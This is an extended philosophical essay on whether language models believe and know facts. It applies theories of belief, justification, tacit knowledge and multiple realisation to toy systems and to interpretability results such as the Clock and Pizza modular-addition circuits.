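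Another worry comes from the philosopher Grace Helton, who argued in 2018 that people believe only what they can give up in the face of strong evidence. A language model's parameters stay the same however much evidence a user provides. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that its activations do respond to evidence in the prompt. The model's active judgements might then count as beliefs even though the lasting information they are based on, which is held in the parameters, does not. In the storing system, the part researchers find easiest to call a belief might therefore be the part that fails Helton's test.

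They expect interpretability to help representationalists most, since researchers can examine everything inside a model. But a model can represent a proposition without taking it to be true, as when it represents what a character in a novel thinks or what a user wrongly assumes. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed conditions for distinguishing beliefs from other representations, but they think the evidence so far leaves the matter open.

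### Verdicts on the four systems

Whether any of the four systems believes that Canberra is the capital also depends on more than its answer to one question. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that language models can learn "A is B" and still fail on "B is A". If the storing system answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital but cannot say which country Canberra is the capital of, it has only part of the pattern a dispositionalist looks for. A representationalist would also doubt that its stored link represents the whole proposition.

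The copying system is the hardest to judge. While the travel article is in its prompt, something inside the system carries the information and drives the answer. But if an attention head merely copies the name, the system would copy "Sydney" just as readily from an obvious joke, and there is no evidence that it takes the article to be true. The case for belief would be much stronger if the system also used the article to work out where to send a letter to the Australian government.

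The table below gives the verdict each theory most naturally supports, assuming that the storing and inferring systems also handle related questions well. Schwitzgebel's "belief\*" is a substitute for belief that leaves out consciousness.

| Theory | Storing system | Inferring system | Copying system, with the article | Table system | What an interpretability finding could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
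| Representationalism (Fodor) | Yes, if the stored link contributes to reasoning and not just to one answer | Yes once it has worked out the answer; before that, only disposed to believe it | Probably not, if it only copies a word | No | Direct evidence for or against the belief, given a theory of content |
| Representationalism based on human psychology (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | Only if it acquires, stores and changes the information much as people do | The same condition applies | Very unlikely | No | Evidence about how the system forms and revises its states |
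| Dispositionalism without consciousness (belief\*) | Yes | Yes, even before anyone asks | Only while the article is there, and only if it affects other answers too | Yes, up to the table's length limit | A prediction of how far the dispositions extend to untested questions |
| Dispositionalism with consciousness (Schwitzgebel) | In-between at best, unless the system is conscious | In-between at best, unless the system is conscious | Further from belief than the storing system | In-between at best, unless the system is conscious | The same prediction, but no answer about consciousness without a theory of it |
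| Interpretationism (Dennett, Davidson) | Yes, if beliefs and desires explain its behaviour as a whole | Yes, on the same condition | Possibly, as a belief that changes with whatever it reads | Yes, unless the theory adds a restriction on inner structure to meet Block's argument | Signs of hidden behaviour that would favour a different interpretation |

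## Choosing what knowledge requires beyond belief

Suppose a researcher has settled on a theory of belief and shown that the storing system believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. The system may still not know it, because knowledge depends partly on things outside the network.

Philosophers call knowledge factive because it requires truth. For instance, a language model might have learned that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. When Messi leaves the club, the model will stop knowing this, even if all its parameters stay the same. So a researcher who could read every belief in a network would still have to check the world to find out which were knowledge. Simple facts, such as a country's capital or a footballer's club, are easy to check. But most accounts of knowledge also exclude beliefs that are true only by luck, and checking the facts doesn't show whether a belief is true by luck.

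### Two identical networks

Imagine two teams that train a network each. They start from the same parameters and use the same text in the same order, so they end up with identical networks. The only difference is where the text came from. Geographers wrote the first team's text and checked every fact. Pranksters wrote the second team's text, making up a capital for each country without looking anything up, and by an astonishing fluke they got all of them right. This gives an argument against relying on internal evidence alone:

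1. The two networks have the same parameters, and the same activations on every prompt.
2. The geographers' network knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the pranksters' network does not.
3. So a network's parameters and activations do not settle whether it knows something, even when the thing is true.

The first premise is true by construction, so everything depends on the second.

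Externalists about justification hold that facts the believer is unaware of can help to justify a belief. According to reliabilism, the best-known externalist theory, justification depends on whether the belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as learning from careful geographers rather than from pranksters. Stephens's *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* discusses a version of reliabilism that Hilary Kornblith based on the scientific study of animal minds. The theory suits animals well, since a jay that remembers where it buried its acorns cannot give reasons for its belief.

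Reliabilists do have to say which process they mean, because both networks used the same process if it is described as learning from text by gradient descent. There is no agreed rule for choosing the description. But an externalist can reach the same verdict by asking what would have happened if the capital had been Melbourne. The geographers would have written "Melbourne" and their network would have learned it, while the pranksters would have written "Canberra" anyway.

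Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is available to the believer from the inside. A brain in a vat could have exactly the experiences of an ordinary person looking at a tree. The brain would be wrong about the tree, but it seems just as justified as the person. Schwarz lists the vat among the standard objections to externalism, along with a clairvoyant whose visions are reliable but who has no reason to trust them. An internalist has to say that our two networks are equally justified, since they are the same inside.

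It doesn't follow that they know equally much. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the kind Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. John sees a dog in a field and takes it for a sheep. A real sheep is also in the field, hidden from him. John's belief that there is a sheep in the field is justified, but it is true only by luck, and few philosophers would say that he knows. An internalist who requires knowledge to be free of this kind of luck can say the same of the pranksters' network, and so accept the second premise after all. Or the internalist can say that neither network is justified, because neither has any evidence about who wrote its text.

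The philosopher Crispin Sartwell argued in 1992 that knowledge is just true belief. On his view, both networks know, provided they have beliefs at all. He doesn't count lucky guesses as beliefs, because he thinks a belief has to belong to a system of related beliefs. That requirement doesn't exclude the pranksters' network, whose beliefs are just as well connected as the other network's.

Sartwell's thin notion of knowledge is good enough for some purposes. If a safety researcher wants to find out whether a model knows the diamond is gone, it hardly matters whether the model was lucky, because a model can act just as effectively on a lucky true belief. Reliability matters more to someone who plans to keep training the model on the same source. The two networks give the same answers today, but another batch of text from the pranksters would soon make the network trained on their text much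 worse.

Different mechanisms may realise the same piece of knowledge, which is the problem of multiple realisation. If the second premise is right, there is a further problem, because the same mechanism, copied exactly, may amount to knowledge in one network and only to true belief in another.

### Five definitions and a survey

Researchers often say that a language model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may answer "Berlin" to this wording and "Hamburg" to another. They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, suggested how to test a language model against each, and asked 105 people how far they agreed with the definitions. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "disagreed"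 means a rating of 1 or 2.

| Knowledge is ... | Suggested test | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, as part of a consistent system that includes everything that follows from it | Measure the model's confidence in the statement and its consequences, and look for contradictions | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Measure confidence, then find training text that states the fact, or sound reasoning that supports it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
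| A basic state that we can't define in terms of belief | None recommended | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief that results from intellectual virtue, meaning that it comes from aiming at the truth | Show that the answer came from training text the model can tell is reliable, or from a prompt that we know is reliable | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps the believer to make correct, relevant predictions | As for true belief, but check only relevant consequences and tolerate some errors | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

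Fierro and colleagues tried some of the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model failed the test for true belief. It passed the test for predictions, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. It also passed the test for justification, because when asked for a step-by-step explanation, it correctly described platypuses as unusual mammals that lay eggs.

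The failure is not very convincing. People say that dogs have four legs without denying that some dogs have three, and the model may have meant its remark about mammals in the same way. The definition is also far too strict. To know any arithmetic, someone who believes the axioms would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, and nobody does. As Fierro and colleagues acknowledge, the survey did not mention this requirement, so its respondents judged a looser definition.

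A model can pass the test for justification by producing a sound explanation that had no influence on its answer, just as people can invent good reasons for something they already believed. To show that the answer depended on the reasoning, a researcher would have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changed.

Intellectual virtue was the most popular idea among the philosophers, and it is the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest using a probe to check whether a model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training text. This could be useful, but the probe would give the same reading in the geographers' network as in the pranksters', so a researcher would also have to investigate the people who wrote the text. Interpretability can help more with the narrower question of whether a model recalled an answer or guessed it. Fierro and colleagues mention a study that excluded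 facts the model could get right even without the essential part of the question, because it must have been guessing those.

The idea that knowledge is a basic state comes from Timothy Williamson. The survey probably provides little evidence about his view, because Fierro and colleagues turn it into the claim that a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", which on one reading is whatever it outputs. Williamson holds that knowing is a state of mind and that one can know only truths. On his view, the two internally identical networks could be in different states of mind, because some states of mind depend on the surroundings.

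The survey also asked whether today's language models know things. Only 11 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. In both groups, more people thought that language models could know things in theory (24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists). The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and the researchers' own contacts, and only about forty were computer scientists, so small differences are not meaningful. But the gap between the two groups is large, so a computer scientist who says "the model knows" may not be making a claim that a philosopher would accept.

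### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

None of the five definitions specifies much about a knower's internal workings. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a kind of knowledge that does, which lies between following an explicit rule and merely behaving as if one did. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have this kind of knowledge.

An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge, because its programmers write "Paris is the capital of France" into a database and the program looks it up. At the other extreme, a system conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever produces them. This condition is so easy to meet that a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed and floppy ears and to a rule about slitted and round pupils, although only one of these features affects its decisions.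 The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem in 1970 about the rules of grammar that speakers supposedly know but cannot state. Many sets of rules fit what speakers say, and the problem is to explain what makes one set the one they know.

Davies's answer is that the real rule corresponds to a common cause inside the system. Budding explains this with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it meets three conditions:

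- **Semantic description.** Its inputs and outputs mean something. Sentences do, so language models meet this condition easily.
- **Causal systematicity.** A single inner mechanism is involved whenever the network gets from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and a different one handles the Brandenburg Gate.
- **Syntactic structure.** All the inputs about the Eiffel Tower share some physical property that makes the network process them with that mechanism.

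A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers but fail the second condition. An experiment can distinguish it from a network with a common mechanism. If a researcher alters that mechanism so that it produces "Rome", all the answers about the Eiffel Tower should change together. In the memorising network, as in the table system, the researcher has to change each answer separately.

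Davies himself thought that neural networks with distributed representations would fail the third condition. Such a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases are not guaranteed to trigger the same mechanism. Budding replies that inputs don't need to share exactly the same property. Language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in their vector space, which can be enough for the inputs to go through the same processing.

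The reply is reasonable, but closeness alone can't be enough. "The capital of Australia" and "the capital of Austria" are presumably close together too, and the model has to treat them differently. Davies's objection may also be weaker than it looks when two phrases share a word, because many transformers start with the same vector for "coffee" in both phrases, and the vectors diverge only in later layers. Budding's looser condition matters more for paraphrases that have no words in common.

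Budding's evidence for a common cause comes from edits by Meng and colleagues that made the model GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in another city. They changed what one feed-forward layer adds when it detects "Eiffel Tower". The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if they had changed a common cause, but there were exceptions. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they also found that edits elsewhere in the model were about as effective. The method that located the fact may therefore not have found the mechanism that matters, or there may be several such mechanisms. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

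If we are looking for tacit knowledge, the requirement of a common cause rules out separate storage of each answer but leaves several possible realisers. The realiser could be a few neurons in one layer, a pattern spread over many layers, or something nobody has thought of yet, as long as it causes all the relevant answers. Researchers partly decide which answers are relevant, since Davies defined systematicity relative to a pattern. A model that stores a fact separately for different tasks may have a common cause for its answers within each task but none for its answers across all of them.

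Tacit knowledge is not knowledge in the usual sense, however, and Budding acknowledges doubts about the name. Knowing the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a country is, while a system could have tacit knowledge without any of the concepts we use to describe it. Also, none of the three conditions requires truth. After the edit, GPT-J's answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome have a common cause, and it meets the conditions just as well as before. The geographers' network and the pranksters' network also meet them equally well. Davies's conditions are therefore better understood as describing what a believer might have to be like inside. Knowledge would also require truth and the absence of luck.

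### Looking for knowledge in physics

Alex Flint tried to define knowledge without assuming anything about beliefs or about which parts of the world are agents. *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has unexpectedly learned a lot about human psychology. Its owners would want to know this, but they couldn't just ask the robot if it might be deceiving them. Rohin Shah, summarising Flint's series in the Alignment Newsletter, noted that we can use probability theory to build a system that gains knowledge, but that there are other ways to gain it. Flint considered four tests for knowledge, looking for one that would work on any physical system.

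A computer can store a map of a coastline as a string of ones and zeros that looks nothing like the coastline. This is a problem for the simplest idea of how a region of space gains knowledge, which is that it comes to resemble its surroundings, as a paper map does while somebody draws it.

*Mutual information*, the measure that Yetman uses for representations, avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the state of the region reduces our uncertainty about the surroundings. But it makes knowledge far too common. Light from the Earth leaves tiny traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock would be gaining an enormous amount of knowledge about human affairs. A commenter called duck_master accepted this, because somebody who examined the rock long enough could in principle recover the information. Flint replied that he was looking for information that is ready for use. A vacuum cleaner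 that had only recorded videos of people would worry him less than one that had worked out how they think.

Duck_master then suggested that information is ready for use when its representation is simple enough. Flint replied that marks on a piece of wood recording the moon's path over many nights are very simple, but much less useful than a textbook on Newtonian mechanics, even one in a complicated file format.

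Flint's next attempt counted only information in a *digital abstraction layer*, such as the ones and zeros in a memory chip. Many arrangements of electrons count as the same "one", and somebody who knows only the ones and zeros can still predict what the computer will do next. This excludes the traces on the rock, which don't form such a layer. But under this definition, a computer that stores all its camera footage would know more than a person who forgets most of what they see and builds a useful model from the rest. Any definition based purely on the amount of information will have this problem, because turning a recording into a model cannot add information about the scene and usually removes some.

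The last definition is about *effects on action*. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint imagines a go-kart whose computer uses a camera to plan for each bend. As the kart enters a right-hand bend, we freeze the world and replace the bend with a left-hand one. The kart will take the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally, because it is already set up to turn right. A cruder kart that drives straight ahead until it hits a wall will do equally well either way, even if its hard drive is full of recordings. So we can measure a system's knowledge by how much worse it does after the switch.

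In the counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anybody uses it. The map never affects what anyone does, yet knowledge seems to have been building up on board. One commenter thought we say this only because we expect somebody to be able to read a map. Another distinguished the knowledge a thing contains from the knowledge a particular agent can get out of it, and pointed out that by the first standard the go-kart's recordings should count as knowledge too.

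The ship example seems less of a problem for a functionalist than for Flint. A functional role includes what a state *typically* causes, and a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, the map would have guided the ship if the ship had survived. But this answer relies on knowing what maps are for and who reads them, and Flint was trying to do without such assumptions.

In another comment on Flint's series, Chloe Thompson suggested a measure of knowledge that applies to a single object. By this measure, a map contains knowledge even if somebody put a dot on it at random and happened to mark the right place. She thought this an advantage, since we could then say whether an inscribed rock from space contains knowledge without finding out who carved it. By her measure, the two identical networks contain the same knowledge. Ordinary mutual information gives a different result, because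 it is defined over a range of ways things could have gone. If Australia's capital had been different, the geographers' network would have been different too, but the pranksters' would not. So only the geographers' network carries information about the capital. Nobody could discover this by examining one network on its own, so even a purely physical definition of knowledge may require evidence from outside the network.

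### Which of the four systems knows

The storing system is the easiest case for an externalist. If it learned from careful sources that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and believes this, then it knows it, even if it cannot identify the source. Few people can say where they learned this fact either. A strict internalist might deny that either they or the system are justified. The system also has tacit knowledge if a single stored link produces its answers however the question is phrased.

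The inferring system has a reason for its answer, so an internalist should prefer it. The reason is imperfect because parliaments don't always meet in capitals. The Dutch parliament, for example, meets in The Hague, although the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. The method is right about most countries, but reliabilists disagree about how reliable a method must be to produce knowledge.

This system is also a problem for the account of tacit knowledge. Budding says that a common cause should be involved in all the answers of one type and in no others. But the stored fact that parliament meets in Canberra contributes to the system's answers about both the capital and parliament, so a researcher who edited it would change both. Read strictly, the account implies that the inferring system has no tacit knowledge of the capital. That seems wrong, because using one fact to answer several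 kinds of question is part of what makes a system good at reasoning. It would be better to require a common cause but allow it to contribute to other types of answer.

The copying system probably does not know the answer, because it probably does not believe it. Even if we grant that it has a belief while the travel article is in its prompt, that belief is only as reliable as the article. On the virtue account, a researcher could show that the answer came from the article and check that the article is reliable, but the credit for the answer would then belong mostly to whoever chose the article.

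On Davies's account, the table system has no tacit knowledge, since each of its entries works independently of the others. But if the table's behaviour is enough for it to have beliefs, then Sartwell's view implies that it knows the capital of Australia. So does reliabilism, provided that the people who filled in the table checked their facts. Neither view rules out knowledge in a table, so anyone who denies that the table knows must either require more of belief or add a condition on inner structure like Davies's.

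## Deciding whether two mechanisms realise the same state

Suppose a researcher trains the storing system twice, from different random starting parameters. Both copies answer "Canberra", but hardly any of their parameters or activations match. Two networks can differ in every parameter and activation and still work in exactly the same way, so this mismatch alone doesn't show that one belief has two different realisers. The researcher needs a way to tell which differences make the mechanisms different.

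### Rotating a layer

Take a small network that turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $h = Ax$ and then into an output $y = Bh$, where $A$ and $B$ are matrices of parameters. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose $R^\top$ undoes this, so $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. Now replace $A$ with $RA$, and $B$ with $BR^\top$. The new hidden activations are $h' = Rh$, and the new output is

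$BR^\top h' = BR^\top R h = Bh = y$.

The network gives the same output as before for every possible input, although its hidden activations have changed.

For example, let $R$ be a quarter turn anticlockwise, and suppose that some sentence produces the activations $h = (3, 1)$. In the rotated network it produces $(-1, 3)$. A probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ and a threshold of 2 simply checks whether the first activation is above 2. In the original network its score is 3, which correctly indicates that the information is there. In the rotated network the same probe gives −1, which wrongly indicates that it isn't. The right probe for the rotated network is $Rw = (0, 1)$, which gives 3 again. This works for every input, because

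$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w^\top R^\top R h = w \cdot h$.

The old probe's failure is therefore no evidence that the rotated network lacks the information. Ablation can mislead in the same way. If $R$ were an eighth of a turn, $Rw$ would be about $(0.71, 0.71)$, and two neurons would share the information that one neuron used to carry. A researcher who ablated neurons one at a time might conclude that only the first network stores the fact in one place.

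The example depends on the hidden layer being linear. If the layer also turned negative values into zero, $(-1, 3)$ would become $(0, 3)$, and rotating it back would give $(3, 0)$ instead of $(3, 1)$. Even then, we could reorder the neurons without changing the output, and a layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ possible orders. In a linear layer we could also stretch the activations and undo the stretch in the next layer. Unlike a rotation, a stretch changes the distances between activation vectors, which is a problem for some methods of comparing networks.

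### Fodor's argument and local reductions

There are infinitely many rotations, but nobody would want to say that the rotated networks have infinitely many different mechanisms. Philosophers have disagreed about harder cases ever since Putnam argued that different physical states can realise one mental state. In 1974 Fodor used this idea to argue that psychology does not reduce to physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, his argument was roughly this:

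1. If psychology reduces to physics, a law connects each psychological kind with a physical kind.
2. Many different physical states realise a psychological kind, so only a long list ("this state or that state or ...") corresponds to it in physics.
3. Such a list is very unlikely to be a physical kind or to appear in any law of physics.
4. So psychology very probably does not reduce to physics.

Fodor still thought every individual psychological event was a physical event. His point was about which categories are useful for explanation. Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example in 1984. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict he will dial another 1, because we know he wants to report an emergency and knows the number. A description of his neurons and muscles would cover only one of the countless ways of learning the number and seeing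 a crash, so it would miss what he shares with everyone else who makes that call.

Robert Richardson objected in 1979 that reduction requires less than Fodor thought. Each physical state only has to guarantee the psychological one, even if other physical states do too. Such a guarantee also lets researchers infer a belief from a mechanism, but failing to find that mechanism doesn't let them rule the belief out.

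David Lewis suggested in 1969 that the identity theorist should specify which kind of creature an identity claim covers. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" seem to contradict each other until we add "this week" and "last week". Similarly, pain might be one state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim later called this local reduction, and gave it the form "if a system has structure $S$, then it is in mental state $M$ if and only if it is in physical state $P$". Temperature is a well-known example. It is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas, and something slightly different in a solid, where molecules can only vibrate. Even a vacuum can have a temperature, but physicists don't conclude from these differences that temperature is irreducible.

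Interpretability researchers usually aim for what amounts to a local reduction, such as an account of how one model represents a certain fact. But Horgan suggested that even a single individual might realise the same mental state in different ways, though he stressed that nobody knew whether this happened. If it happens in a language model, a local reduction might hold only for one model on one type of prompt. That could still be useful to somebody monitoring the model, but it would leave out what the model's belief has in common with anyone else's.

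The evidence from brains is mixed. Kim and John Bickle pointed out that brain scans show much the same areas active when different people do the same task, which would be surprising if realisers varied widely. Carrie Figdor replied in 2010 that scans also show different areas active in different people, and sometimes in one person repeating a task. She argued that some of these cases are genuine multiple realisation.

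### Which differences count

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that many supposed cases of multiple realisation come from describing minds at a coarser grain than brains. If we describe hunger loosely enough for humans and octopuses to share it, but count every difference between their brains, we will find one mental state with many realisers. They held that psychological and neural kinds correspond across species when we describe both at the same grain.

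It is easy to make this mistake with networks, because "Both models know the capital of Australia" is a loose description and a list of eight billion parameters is an extremely detailed one. But Bechtel and Mundale don't specify which grain to use. If we describe beliefs finely enough, no two people share one, since their confidence and reasons always differ a little. We usually describe beliefs much more loosely. One person may believe that Canberra is the capital because a teacher said so, and another because parliament meets there. They would change their minds in response to different evidence, but we still say that they believe the same thing. If we apply the same standard to machines, the storing system and the inferring system can share a belief, provided that each meets the other requirements for having it.

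#### Shapiro's dilemma

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a difference between two mechanisms matters only if it affects how they do their job. A red corkscrew and a blue one are not two realisations of a corkscrew, and neither are a steel one and an aluminium one if both metals are strong enough. He posed a dilemma for anyone who claims that one function has two realisers. If the two mechanisms share the properties that matter for the function, they aren't different realisers. If they don't, few interesting laws will be true of both, and there is little reason to put them in the same kind. All mousetraps can catch mice, but Shapiro called generalisations like this "numbingly dull".

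The dilemma is less threatening for belief than for mousetraps, because beliefs support many generalisations. For example, people who believe that their train will be late tend to warn whoever is meeting them, and stop worrying when they hear that it is on time. If hundreds of generalisations like these held for both a human and a machine with very different insides, the similarity would hardly be trivial. A defender of Shapiro could say that the two systems must then share some internal organisation too. That may be true, but we would need to find that organisation to know, and we can't assume that it will be the one we found in the first system.

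Ken Aizawa gave another answer, based on differences that compensate for each other. Suppose two neurons contribute 2 and 3 to a score in one network, and 4 and 1 in another. Both networks get a score of 5. So mechanisms can differ in properties that affect the result and still produce the same result. But the dispute is about whether the mechanisms are of different kinds, and a difference in how much each neuron contributes may be too small to make them so.

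#### Polger and Shapiro's conditions

Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned these ideas into a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. In simplified form, two systems are a case of multiple realisation if they meet four conditions:

1. The science that studies the function puts both systems in the same kind.
2. The science that studies the mechanisms puts them in different kinds.
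3. The features that make the mechanisms different are among those that enable both systems to perform the function.
4. The difference between the mechanisms does more than account for some small difference in how the systems perform.

Polger and Shapiro call systems that meet all four conditions "differently the same". Two corkscrews that differ only in colour fail the third condition, because colour doesn't help pull corks. According to their 2016 book, camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects meet all four.

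A famous experiment on ferrets fails to show that two different mechanisms can realise the same function. Experimenters rerouted signals from the animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. But they saw much worse than normal ferrets, so the difference in their brains may explain only the difference in their sight. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that the rewired area had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of normal visual cortex.

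The rotated network also fails to count as a different realisation. Its activations are different, but the choice of coordinates doesn't help it get the right output. The two networks go through the same steps, and an exact translation maps one onto the other.

The test relies on sciences that have already sorted functions and mechanisms into kinds. Danny Booth objected that scientists often leave it to philosophers to say when two mental states are the same, and Mark Couch that scientists in one field may disagree about how to classify things. This weakness matters a lot for AI, because there is no agreed classification of the algorithms inside networks, and certainly none of beliefs in machines. Mazviita Chirimuuta also complained that the fourth condition would exclude many cases, important to biologists, in which an organism keeps a function going despite changes to its parts. The conditions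 are still a useful list of what somebody has to show, and simple networks are a good place to try them out.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock face with 59 hours. Many of the networks learned to represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle,

$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$,

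where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. From there, Zhong and colleagues described two different ways of getting to the sum.

The Clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together these make 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To do this, a network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points, as in the school formula $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score,

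$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$,

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm starts by finding the point halfway between $E_a$ and $E_b$, which is inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre that points to 15 degrees one way and 195 degrees the other. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, and the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. This takes absolute values, which are easy to compute with neurons that turn negative numbers into zero. The score is

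$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)| \cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The extra factor makes the scores smaller when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the first pair's sum (8) from the second's (10). Networks can overcome this by using several circles, with the numbers arranged differently on each.

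#### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, to one with the usual learned attention. Both types of network got every sum right, so the researchers needed other evidence.

They first measured how a small change to each number's vector affects the scores. Changing $E_a$ has the same effect as changing $E_b$ if a network uses only the midpoint, but if it multiplies the two, the effect of changing one depends on the other. On a measure of how symmetric the two effects are, where the maximum is 100 per cent, the constant-attention network reached 99.37 per cent and the other network 33.36 per cent.

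They also measured how much the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between the two numbers. On a scale where 1 means no dependence, the constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the other 0.85. When they removed all but one circle, the constant-attention network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely at certain differences between the numbers, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in this network's scores on each of its three main circles, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

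When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed learned attention into constant attention, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some networks appeared to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that mastered the task represented numbers on circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the other networks' algorithms for later study.

If this description is right, the Clock and Pizza networks are a good example of multiple realisation, because they compute the same sums and differ in the operations that produce them. They may not do quite the same thing, since Pizza is less confident about some pairs than others. That difference matters if confidence is part of the function we are interested in, as it sometimes is for belief, but not if the function is just to give the right answer.

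#### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 cast doubt on the description itself. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both types of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on that group's circle, and together the groups pick out the right one.

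McCracken and colleagues compared Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. On this account, the two are realisations of one algorithm. There is still multiple realisation, but at a lower level, and whether we count the networks as doing the same thing depends on how finely we describe them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and denied that the two circuits differ even at the lower level. They looked at whole groups of neurons in the layer after attention, including those in two networks that Zhong's team had published. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, the inputs formed the same filled disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The dependence on the difference between the two numbers, which Zhong's team took to be the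 mark of a Pizza, also appeared in the Clock. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different shape in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. These networks keep a separate circle for each number, forming a doughnut shape, or torus. The researchers count the disc and the torus as members of one family because flattening the torus gives the disc. But flattening loses information: a linear probe can read the first number's position from the torus, while no probe could tell from the disc which number came first, because $3 + 10$ and $10 + 3$ are the same point there. A researcher who wanted to reuse a probe for the first number would have to treat the two as different mechanisms, even if they belong to the same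 family.

The case for two algorithms is now much weaker than it looked in 2023. The differences that Zhong's team measured still need an explanation, but they might be differences of degree within one kind of mechanism, in which case the networks would fail Polger and Shapiro's second condition. It took more than two years to get this far with a task that has only 3,481 possible questions, so nobody should be very confident about counting the mechanisms behind a belief in a large language model.

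### Evidence that networks converge

If separately trained networks nearly always ended up with the same mechanism, multiple realisation would be possible but rare, and researchers could learn about many models by studying one. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell looked for a way to check this in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and a longer paper in 2000, which asked how two networks could represent the same thing when their weights and even their numbers of neurons differ. They proposed comparing the distances between activations. If one network represents cats as close to dogs and far from cars, we can check whether the other does too, without matching up any neurons. In their experiments, networks that learned the same categorisation task ended up with similar hidden representations, even when their inputs were encoded differently.

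Comparing the distances between activations is a good answer to Ramsey and colleagues' complaint that networks with the same information may have nothing in common. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the method correctly treats a rotated network as the same. However, it can wrongly treat a stretched network as different. If we multiply one activation by ten and divide it by ten in the next layer, the distances change a lot even though the computation stays the same. Dissimilar distances are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms.

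#### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, a researcher can give captions to a language model and the matching pictures to a vision model. For each caption, the researcher finds the ten other captions with the most similar activations, does the same for the matching picture, and counts how many of the neighbours match. Huh and colleagues found more overlap in more capable models, but only a very weak trend when they used a measure that compares all the distances at once.

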